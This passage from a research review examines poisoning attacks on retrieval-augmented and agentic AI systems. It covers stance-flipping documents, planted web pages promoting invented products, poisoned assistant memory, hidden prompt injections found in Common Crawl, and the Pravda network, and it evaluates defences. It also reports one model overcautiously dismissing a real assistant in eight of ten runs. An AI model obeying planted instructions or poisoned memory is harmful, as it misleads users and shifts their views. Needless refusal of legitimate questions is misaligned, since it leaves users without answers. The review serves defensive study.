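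Refusals shouldn't be given a stance score. Yang and colleagues leave three kinds of output off the scale and count each separately: refusals, answers blocked by a content filter, and answers whose label the software can't read. Suppose a system gives supportive answers to five questions, then refuses two of them after its prompt is changed. Scoring the refusals as 0 would lower the average from +1 to +0.6, which would make the system look more balanced even though its three remaining answers are as one-sided as before.

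Leaving refusals out can also shift the average by changing which questions are counted, as happens when a system refuses mainly on topics where it used to lean one way. Comparing only the questions the system answered both before and after the attack would avoid this.

### How much do answers vary without an attack?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses words partly at random. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next word. Gong and colleagues set it to 1.0 for Topic-FlipRAG to imitate real use, and to zero for DiscourseFlip to reduce random changes in stance.

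In Chen and colleagues' repeated run of the clean system, the averages understate how much the answers moved, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. With Llama-3-8B, two of the 30 answers moved in the chosen direction, but the ASV was −0.03, so other answers must have moved a total of at least three steps the other way. Counting both directions, the answers moved an average of at least 0.17 steps per question with Llama-3-8B, 0.13 with Mixtral and 0.07 with Vicuna.

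Nearly all of this cancels out in Chen and colleagues' version of the ASV. It doesn't in the Topic-FlipRAG version, which Gong and colleagues define as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i'-x_i\right|$$

Here random moves in opposite directions add up, which is why the clean system's ASV was already about half the value under attack.

Gong and colleagues subtract the clean value, which is a reasonable but inexact correction. It can understate the effect, because a successful attack overrides some of the random movement, which the subtraction then removes a second time. It can also overstate the effect, because the corrected score would still be positive if planted documents only made the answers more erratic, with as many moving one way as the other. Chen and colleagues' definition avoids both problems, and researchers could use it with the same data.

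Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much the result might vary with other topics. Their software repeatedly draws topics at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages gives the 95% interval. Drawing whole topics is sensible because the five questions on one topic are likely to retrieve similar documents, and treating the questions as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

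### What happened to the readers?

A shift in the answers matters mainly if it affects readers. The Wuhan researchers tested whether it does in three small experiments, one for each attack. In all three, participants rated their own opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

For FlippedRAG, Chen and colleagues divided 54 people into two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering system with a clean knowledge base, and the other used the same system after the attack. The participants didn't know the purpose of the experiment and couldn't talk to each other. Afterwards, they gave their opinions on three topics.

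The Topic-FlipRAG experiment had almost the same design. Its 54 college students, 29 men and 25 women, were again in two groups of 27. Each student had three rounds of questions and answers on each of two topics. Gong and colleagues report the opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts their figures to the original seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Topic | Attacker's side | Clean group | Poisoned group | Difference as a share of the scale |
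|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 | 5.55 | 11% |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Opposition | 3.59 | 2.70 | 15% |
| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 4.70 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Should people become vegetarian? | Support | 3.7 | 4.7 | 16% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Should humans colonise space? | Opposition | 5.6 | 4.5 | 17% |

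All five differences are in the attacker's direction. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 20% shift in users' views, which matches the average of the first three rows. That average depends heavily on medical aid in dying, where the clean group leaned towards support and the poisoned group towards opposition. On genetically modified organisms, both groups were in favour, the poisoned group somewhat more so. Students who read the poisoned answers about space colonisation still slightly favoured it on average.

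Chen and colleagues report that all three differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. Approximate 95% intervals, calculated from their means and standard deviations, are 0.04 to 1.3 points for genetically modified organisms, 0.2 to 1.6 for corporate tax and 1.1 to 3.0 for medical aid in dying. An effect probably exists on each topic, but its size is very uncertain.

Gong and colleagues report only group averages for Topic-FlipRAG, with no significance test. If the students' opinions varied about as much as those in the FlippedRAG experiment, the confidence interval around each difference would extend between 0.6 and 1 point either way. The differences are about one point, so the intervals might exclude zero or just reach it.

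Neither experiment measured opinions beforehand, so the percentages compare two groups and don't show how much any individual's opinion changed. With only 27 people in each group, one group may have started out more favourable to vegetarianism than the other. Neither account explains how the researchers assigned people to the groups, which makes that risk harder to judge.

### Opinions before and after

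The DiscourseFlip experiment is better designed. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 college students to three groups and had them ask a system about Joe Biden and LeBron James. Two groups had four rounds of questions and answers on each topic and rated their opinions before and after. Opinions remained largely stable in the group that used a clean system. In the group that used a poisoned one, 51.85% of the students moved in the attacker's direction, which would be 14 of 27. The mean shifts were 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James, or about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale.

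It isn't clear whose shifts these averages include. If they cover the whole group, the 14 students who moved must have shifted by at least 2.6 points each on average, such as from mild support to fairly firm opposition after four answers. If they cover only those who moved, those students shifted by about 1.4 points each on average, and the whole group moved by about 12% of the scale at most. The second reading seems more plausible and is closer to most of the results from the other two experiments. But neither percentage is a possible average for 27 or 14 people who all answered in whole points, so Gong and colleagues may have calculated them another way.

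The 51.85% should also be compared with the share of the clean group that moved in the attacker's direction. People who answer the same question twice often give a slightly different rating the second time, and some will move that way by chance. Gong and colleagues describe the clean group's changes as natural variation but don't report this share. If it were a fifth, the attack would account for the shift in roughly a third of the exposed students rather than half.

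### Could people tell?

Students in the third DiscourseFlip group used the poisoned system and judged whether its answers were normal or showed signs of deliberate manipulation, rather than giving their own opinions. If they saw signs of manipulation, they also said what it was about.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation concerning the real target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulation concerning something else | 52% | 41% |
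| Normal answers | 26% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack is well camouflaged, because in over 85% of judgements, averaged over the two topics, students either found nothing wrong or named the wrong target. But 74% of the students suspected manipulation in the Biden answers, and 48% did in the James answers. A user who distrusts an answer may discount it without knowing who is behind it or whose reputation is at stake. The target is also easy to mistake, because the attack works through questions about related subjects.

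These figures would mean more if another group had judged clean answers in the same way, because asking people to look for manipulation encourages them to find it. If 70% of students had also suspected the clean answers, the 74% would show that they couldn't tell the difference, whereas a rate of only 10% would show that most had noticed something real. Ordinary users, whom nobody has asked to look for manipulation, would probably be less suspicious.

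### How far do these results reach?

The three experiments make it likely that one-sided answers influence the opinions people report. The effect went in the attacker's direction on all seven topics, which included both propositions and public figures. But the experiments involved only 189 people in total, at least 135 of them students, and the researchers chose the topics.

The researchers also chose topics whose answers they had poisoned, and they don't report how far the stance of those answers had moved. FlippedRAG changed the answers on only 30% to 57% of topics in the automated tests. If the participants read answers that the attack had clearly reversed, the results show the effect of a successful attack. The average effect of an attempted attack would be smaller, since on many topics users would read much the same answer as they would without the attack.

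Participants may also have reported what they had just read instead of what they believed. Someone who reads three or four answers against corporate tax and is then asked about it may assume that the researchers want a response based on those answers. This can happen even if participants don't know the purpose of the experiment. Comparing them with the clean group doesn't correct for it, because that group read more balanced answers, which would not have suggested a response on one side. In the DiscourseFlip experiment, answering the same question before and after reading could have made the purpose easier to guess.

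Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the target question with unrelated ones, asking about it a few days later in a separate survey, or measuring a choice instead of an opinion, such as which of two campaigns should receive a small donation. The existing experiments compare a one-sided answer with a more balanced one, so they don't show whether people trust the argument more because a search assistant presents it. Adding a group that reads the planted documents without the system's answer would help test this.

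None of the three experiments shows whether the shifts in opinion last. The participants gave their opinions after using the system, and the researchers report no later survey. A one-point shift could fade by the next morning, or it could last because the person remembers the arguments and never looks for others. Repetition might also matter. The participants saw the same side of the argument three or four times in one sitting, but Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip aim to influence many related answers, so a regular user could see it for weeks.

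Researchers can't easily measure how long a change in opinion lasts while treating participants fairly. Chen and colleagues explained the attack to all participants after the experiment, as their ethics approval required, and offered to show them the clean system's answers. A follow-up survey a month later would have measured the opinions of people who knew that somebody had tried to manipulate them. To avoid this, researchers would have to delay the explanation until after the follow-up survey, leaving some participants with a manipulated view of a real controversy in the meantime.

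## Do current commercial systems succumb, and has anyone tried this in practice?

Researchers have tested how commercial models sold in 2026 respond once an attacker's text reaches them. Others have searched the open web to see what planted content people actually publish, but these searches rarely show whether it changed the answers users received.

### Planted pages and invented products

A search agent is a language-model search system that chooses its own web searches, reading the results of each before it searches again or writes its answer. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents recommend a product because an attacker's pages praise it. They prepared 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and made up a product or service for the attacker to promote in each. For example, for a question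 about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the planted pages promote a supplement that doesn't exist.

The agents received up to ten real Google results per search, but the attacker's pages replaced either the top result or the top three. The test therefore assumes that the attacker has already achieved a high ranking, which may be the hardest part in practice.

An answer counts as an endorsement if it recommends the product or treats it as a legitimate choice, even if it also advises the user to consult a professional. GPT-5.4 mini classified the answers. Without planted pages, no model endorsed any of the products in 572 runs.

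Three of the attacker's six methods rarely worked. On average, commands to the model hidden in the page succeeded 0.3% of the time, hidden text posing as evidence succeeded 2.4% of the time, and naming the product in the search-result summary but not on the page succeeded 1.2% of the time. The table shows the average over all six methods, followed by the three more successful ones.

| Model | All six methods | One page posing as an authority | Three separate pages that agree | Three pages linked by citations |
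|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
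| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The choice of model made more difference than the subject of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invented product in 264 attacked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the invented product in nearly three out of four cases when three pages agreed.

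Chen, Ren and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages with Gemini 3 Flash. One page in the style of the agreeing sources succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single authoritative page or moving the pages down the list of ten had almost no effect. The model seems to have responded to the number of apparently independent sources, which an attacker can easily fake.

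### Why some models resisted

Claude Sonnet often pointed out that the planted results looked coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen, Ren and colleagues think it relied more on its training. Relying on training is a good defence against a brand that doesn't exist, though it may work less well against a real but inferior product, which the model would recognise.

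A side test supports this caution. Its planted pages recommended made-up skills (add-ons that a user installs to give an assistant new abilities). In 18 cases with three agreeing pages, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet accepted none.

However, Claude Sonnet's caution also hurt its answers to legitimate questions. When Chen, Ren and colleagues asked it about skills for OpenClaw, a real personal assistant, without planting any pages, it gave no useful answer in any of ten cases and wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills in eight.

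Some answers moved towards the attacker's claim without endorsing it. A judge scored every answer from 0 (the reference answer) to 1 (the attacker's claim). Among the answers that did not endorse the claim, 15.0% of those exposed to the linked pages still moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. For the hidden commands the figure was 2.5%, much of which may be random variation. Eight of Claude Sonnet's 264 answers moved this far.

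These partial shifts are the study's closest measure of stance. Chen, Ren and colleagues think it plausible that the same methods would work on questions of opinion, but they did not test any. A low rate in this study doesn't imply that a model would resist manipulation on such questions. Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company as Claude Sonnet, shifted its stance when Yang and colleagues gave it accurate but one-sided documents, which contain no invented brand to raise suspicion.

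### An assistant's stored memory

Many personal assistants keep notes between conversations. OpenClaw, for example, stores them in a file on the user's computer. The assistant writes the notes itself, recording facts, preferences and the results of earlier tasks.

Stored memory of the kind in OpenClaw goes into the model's standing instructions, so an entry is present whatever the user asks, without having to be retrieved. A poisoned document in a shared knowledge base, by contrast, has to outrank other documents each time someone asks a question. The attacker's difficulty with memory is getting the entry written. That entry affects one user, possibly for as long as the file exists, while a poisoned document can affect everyone who uses the knowledge base.

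In the 2027 conference paper *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues studied how biased social media comments could enter this memory. Their attacker posts the comments under popular threads and publishes a skill that summarises social media. The user has to install the skill, which then makes the assistant keep the attacker's comments. The researchers ran all their experiments on their own replica of a social network.

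The test included 100 US policy issues, so part of it measured stance on contested questions. The table shows how often answers took the attacker's side on these issues, and the average across all four subject areas: politics, public figures, celebrity rumours and competing brands.

| Model | Politics: clean → poisoned | All four areas: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.5% → 93% | 26.6% → 97.8% |
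| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% → 95.5% | 16.6% → 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.5% → 94% | 41.8% → 91.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had endorsed none of the invented products, took the attacker's side on nearly every policy issue, probably because it treats its own notes as more trustworthy than a web page. The policy questions also left more room for opinion. When Seo and colleagues planted support for well-known conspiracy claims, which contradicted what the model had learnt in training, only 28% of the answers endorsed them. The share rose to 63% when they replaced the famous names with invented ones.

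The poisoned memory also affected work on emails. With GPT-5.4 mini, 73% to 100% of summaries reflected the planted bias when it was favourable to the subject, and 93% to 100% when it was unfavourable. GPT-5.5 was less affected by the favourable bias, which appeared in 33.3% of its summaries on celebrities and 50% of those on politics.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because some of the emails already took the attacker's side. Seo and colleagues wrote 120 emails on 40 topics, including supporting, neutral and opposing ones for each. If a third of them were supportive, an assistant that summarized every email faithfully would still score about 33%. GPT-5.5's result on celebrities may therefore show no effect. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's 73% would mean that the attack changed about 60% of the summaries of emails that didn't already support the attacker's side.

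The planted opinions did influence the emails that GPT-5.5 wrote. When the user had expressed no opinion, at least 93% of drafts from both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards the planted one. When the user had explicitly taken the opposite view, GPT-5.5, the more capable model, weakened that view in 87% to 100% of its drafts. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 60% of its drafts about brands and public figures.

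The attack depends heavily on the skill. Seo and colleagues also tried the comments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the parts of the skill that select them and format them for memory. Between 3% and 22% of answers then took the attacker's side, compared with 6.5% to 45% with a clean memory. Biased comments in an ordinary feed thus had little or no effect, and the high rates apply to people who have installed the attacker's software.

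Companies have tried a simpler route to the same memory. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain a hidden request for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This method takes no skill, but the visitor must click the button. Microsoft counted more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't show how many assistants stored the request or later acted on it.

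### How common are planted instructions on the web?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted commands. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Two reviewers then filtered out pages that only discussed such commands, partly by checking similar matches in groups.

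The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 hosts. They found another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Because they searched for the phrases directly, these additional instances can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

The next table shows what the 15,387 instructions were for. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

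| Purpose | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Refusal is not a separate category, but three of the ten most common templates are commands to stop with an error, to give a fixed message and reject further instructions, or to treat the content as off limits. Together they account for 1,965 instances, or 13%, which is a rough minimum because rarer templates may be similar commands. The much larger group of commands to produce random numbers or endless repetition would also leave a user without an answer if the model obeyed.

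No category covers changing an answer's stance on a contested question. The closest is a group of 502 instructions, about 3%, to give a positive review. The search could find only explicit commands, so it would have missed a campaign of one-sided articles like those in the stance experiments. Its results therefore don't rule out attempts to influence opinion.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had put 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

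The instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them in 5 of 800 runs. Even so, the practice may be growing. A Google analysis cited by Khodayari and colleagues found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

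### Site owners who make assistants stop

On the blog aphyr, a site owner describes text that makes Claude end a conversation on reading it, without any need for persuasion. Claude has this response so that developers can test how their software handles a conversation that the model stops for breaking the rules. The site owner put the text on web pages to keep Claude away from them.

The method is unreliable. Claude often reads a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so newly added text may have no effect for a while. In the site owner's tests, Claude also seemed to ignore the text in some parts of a page, including the header.

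Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers site owners an official alternative to ending the conversation. *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* explains how they can keep their pages out of Claude's web search. Claude can then still answer the user from other sites, whereas a page that ends the conversation leaves the user with no answer.

In that respect the page works like a blocker document, although its owner may only want to be left alone. Shafran and colleagues had in mind an attacker who suppresses information that other people have published. Neither the blog post nor the web survey documents such a case.

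### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over poisoning in practice concerns Pravda, a network of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin news stories. Danshyna, in *Don't ask ChatGPT*, reports that the French agency Viginum traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. They argue that it publishes mainly to influence chatbots, not human readers.

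Their audit tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*. The news site Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

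A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different figure, with only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supporting a false claim. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and just four of those answers used them to support the false claim.

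The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came in reply to very specific questions, 14 of them to questions taken from NewsGuard. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully influenced the chatbots, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

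They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with the breakdown above, which lists those answers separately, but nobody outside NewsGuard can check it without the classification rules.

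Both audits asked about stories the network was already known to have spread, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users encounter these claims. The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions. If the chatbots had repeated the false claim as true in every answer to one more question, the rate would have risen from 5% to about 13%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures describe chatbots as they were in the spring of 2025.

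The data-void explanation is convincing about when the network's articles reach an answer, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. A poisoned document is easiest to get retrieved when hardly any other documents cover the subject. An attacker who understood this would choose obscure subjects, or invent a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover. The pattern in the 34 citations is consistent with either such an attack or an accident. The researchers also mention that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

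Most of the Pravda claims are false statements of fact, so this is mainly a case of planted wrong answers. It also involves stance, because about a third of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers treated a debunked story as an open question, which may be enough for a propagandist.

### What would show that somebody did it on purpose?

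Text that only a machine will read is strong evidence that someone intended to influence machines. The hidden requests behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons are text of this kind, as are most of the instructions in the web survey. Pravda's articles are not, because people can read them too.

For visible pages, investigators have to examine the publisher's behavior. Millions of articles with hardly any readers would suggest that the publisher has another audience in mind, though sites that exist only to earn ad money also publish in bulk. If a site showed AI crawlers different text than it showed people, that would be much stronger evidence. Khodayari and colleagues note that their survey would have missed such sites because an ordinary crawler receives the harmless version. If apparently unrelated sites had a common owner, that would show that the publisher hides how many independent voices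 there are. This concealment also separates manipulation from open advocacy.

Statements of purpose are more direct evidence. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that someone in pro-Russian propaganda circles had the idea, but linking it to the Pravda network would require instructions, contracts or messages from the people who run the network.

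Researchers can test what causes the false answers without knowing the motive. Asking a chatbot the same questions with web search switched off would show whether it learnt the false claims in training or got them from retrieved pages. Researchers could also choose equally obscure stories that the network has covered, have reliable outlets publish articles on a random half of them, and ask about all of them again a few weeks later. If the false answers disappeared only for that half, the shortage of other sources would be a cause.

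## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Gong and colleagues list five points where an operator can intervene: the user's question, the knowledge base, the retriever, the retrieved documents and the generator. Most of the defences researchers have tried at these points come from work on jailbreaks or false answers. Some work well against jamming but hardly at all against a change of stance, and a few make refusals more likely.

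### Looking for unnatural text

The word-by-word search produces strings of random tokens, which a language model finds very improbable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 16 equally likely ones.

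Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of about 680 blockers made by search and 250 genuine documents. The average was 291 for the blockers and 16 for the genuine documents. Their results imply that a randomly chosen blocker has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine document about 95% of the time.

That is a good result for a test, but a filter needs a cut-off. If the cut-off wrongly removed 1% of the texts in the Natural Questions knowledge base, the operator would lose about 27,000 genuine texts. Zhang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter in RAG Security Bench, and search-made blockers succeeded on 63% of Natural Questions items with the filter and 59% without it. They attribute this to the variety of sources in a large knowledge base, which makes it hard to set one cut-off for all of them. The filter did somewhat better on HotpotQA, where it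 raised the share of correct answers under the same attack from 19% to 39%.

Perplexity filtering can't help much against blockers written in normal English, such as planted instructions and texts written by another model. In the benchmark, these still succeeded 85% and 88% of the time, respectively, after filtering. An attacker using the search could make its objective favor natural wording, though Shafran and colleagues did not try this.

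Documents that change an answer's stance are even harder to catch, because they are usually fluent essays or ordinary passages with a short prefix. Gong and colleagues compared the perplexity of genuine web passages and texts planted by four attacks. Only the texts from UniC-RAG, which contain commands and optimised strings, stood out. The perplexity of texts from PoisonedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip largely overlapped with that of the genuine passages.

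Another detector in the benchmark flags documents whose vectors are unusually long. It had almost no effect on any attack. But the benchmark is a poor test of this detector because it ranks documents by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so the attacker had no reason to produce long vectors.

### Rephrasing the question

A blocker made for one question may fail if the system rewords that question before searching. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five versions of each of 50 questions. In all but one setting, the retriever still selected the blocker for 59–79% of the new versions. But the jamming rate fell from 32–72% for the original wording to 2–16% for the new versions, apparently because the blocker's random tokens suit one exact prompt, which changes when the question is reworded.

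Rewording also affects questions that nobody has attacked. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of questions lost their answer and 6% to 10% gained one. The totals nearly cancel out, but the losses and gains affect different users. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo turned a question about why people celebrate Holi "in hindi" into a question written in Hindi, and Llama-2-7B replied by explaining Passover.

Rephrasing the question gave little or no protection in Zhang and colleagues' test. The success rate fell only from 59% to 55% for blocker texts made by automated search, and it rose from 87% to 97% for those written by another model. The attacker seems to have planted five texts per question, so a reworded question would still retrieve several. A text that says in plain English that the answer is unknown also fits any wording of the question.

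Rephrasing moderately reduced the attacks' effect on stance, lowering average stance variation (ASV) by 34% for PoisonedRAG, 37% for Topic-FlipRAG and 23% for DiscourseFlip, whose documents cover many questions from the start.

Rewriting the documents works better against blockers made by search. Shafran and colleagues measured jamming rates below 10% in every setting, because rewriting turns the random tokens into ordinary text. But the operator would have to rewrite the whole knowledge base with a language model, and the researchers consider this unrealistic because it would be expensive and would probably make the answers worse.

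### Retrieving more documents

If the attacker has only one blocker document, retrieving more documents gives the generator more genuine text. Shafran and colleagues tested this on 50 questions, using blockers made by search.

| Documents in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 66% | 39% |
| 7 | 59% | 38% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% |

Giving the model ten documents instead of five cut the jamming rate by about a quarter for Llama-2-7B and a third for Vicuna-7B. Even with seven documents, some prompts were too long for these models' context windows, although that matters less for current models.

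Retrieving more documents helps only if the extra ones contain the answer. On the original Natural Questions collection, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks were about as effective however many texts the system retrieved, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. Retrieving more documents can also let in more planted text. When Gong and colleagues raised the number of documents from one to nine, the share of questions for which the system retrieved a DiscourseFlip document grew from 17% to 42%.

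### Training the model to ignore planted commands

An operator can tell the generator in its prompt not to obey commands in the documents, but according to Shafran and colleagues this has worked less well than retraining the model. They tested two retraining methods, StruQ and SecAlign, which both put the operator's instructions and the retrieved text in separate, marked parts of the prompt. StruQ then trains the model to answer as if commands planted in the retrieved text were not there. SecAlign does the same and also trains the model to be less likely to give the answer that would follow the planted command.

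The table shows jamming rates for blockers that aim for the "too little information" refusal.

| Model | Type of blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Planted instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-7B | Word-by-word search | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | Planted instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word-by-word search | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Planted instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |
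| Mistral-7B | Word-by-word search | 35% | 50% | 5% |

StruQ stopped most of the planted instructions on Llama-3-8B and Mistral, but not on the older Llama-7B. Blockers made by search succeeded more often against StruQ than against the undefended model in eight of the nine combinations of model and refusal. SecAlign reduced the success rate of both kinds of attack to 20% or less in every case. Each percentage is based on only 20 questions, so a rise from 35% to 40% is a difference of one question, which is too small to be meaningful. The pattern across all nine combinations is stronger evidence than any single difference.

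SecAlign may also make the model ignore legitimate instructions. Its developers mention this problem, but Shafran and colleagues did not measure how SecAlign affects ordinary answers. They also did not test it against blockers written by another model, which usually contain no command. Accurate but one-sided articles used to manipulate stance also contain no command for the generator to ignore, so there is little reason to expect either method to help against them.

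### Falling back on what the model remembers

RAG Security Bench covers seven defences, among them the perplexity filter, the vector-length detector and rephrasing. The other four change how the system uses the documents it has retrieved:

- InstructRAG tells the model to explain how its answer follows from the documents, and to answer from its own knowledge if they are useless or harmful.
- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows about the question, merge this with the documents and answer from the result.
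- RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each document and combines them by their most important keywords.
- TrustRAG sorts the retrieved documents into clusters, discards suspicious ones, and has the model answer from the rest and its own knowledge.

The next table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Its last column shows the share of correct answers in the Phantom test. Phantom's planted text never reached the prompt in the benchmark's default set-up, so this column gives a rough idea of how much each defence reduces accuracy when no attack gets through.

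| Defence | Wrong answer (PoisonedRAG) | Jamming: planted instruction | Jamming: text by another model | Jamming: word-by-word search | Correct answers, Phantom test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 85% | 87% | 59% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 85% | 88% | 63% | 96% |
| Vector-length detector | 61% | 85% | 87% | 63% | 96% |
| Rephrasing | 62% | 88% | 97% | 55% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
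| AstuteRAG | 58% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 53% | 11% | 11% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 82% |

The last column makes the undefended system look slightly better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues chose questions it had answered. The drop to 69% is still far larger than the variation in the other rows. With rephrasing, refusals in the Phantom test rose from none to 30% of replies. The rephrasing itself probably caused these refusals, since the planted text had scored far too low to be retrieved. Rephrasing may, for instance, have garbled questions that already contained an odd added word.

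Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes to prompting and retrieval protect well against denial of service but do little against targeted wrong answers, and that detection achieves little overall. With a blocking document, the model can still answer from memory if the prompt allows it, but a false document gives it a competing answer. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are more effective against wrong answers that rely on a planted command, cutting the attack's success rate from 94% to just over 40%.

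The near-perfect results against jamming depend on the model already knowing the answer. Natural Questions asks about films, songs and historical events, most of which GPT-4o-mini learnt in training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one fact, planted instructions still jammed 28% of questions with InstructRAG and 37% with AstuteRAG. The customer complaints that the employee wants to hide, or the business owner's bad reviews, exist only in the knowledge base, so a model that discards the documents can only guess.

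TrustRAG seems to rely the most on the model's memory. In its logs, it often removed every retrieved document, even when all of them were genuine. It answered 56% to 61% of HotpotQA questions correctly whatever the attack, compared with 92% to 98% for the undefended system without an attack. That loss removes much of the reason for retrieving documents.

### Defences against a change of stance

The benchmark does not cover stance, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers who built the attacks and have an interest in showing that defences fail. Chen and colleagues tried several defences against FlippedRAG and judged all of them insufficient. Gong and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, covering DiscourseFlip and adapted versions of PoisonedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and UniC-RAG.

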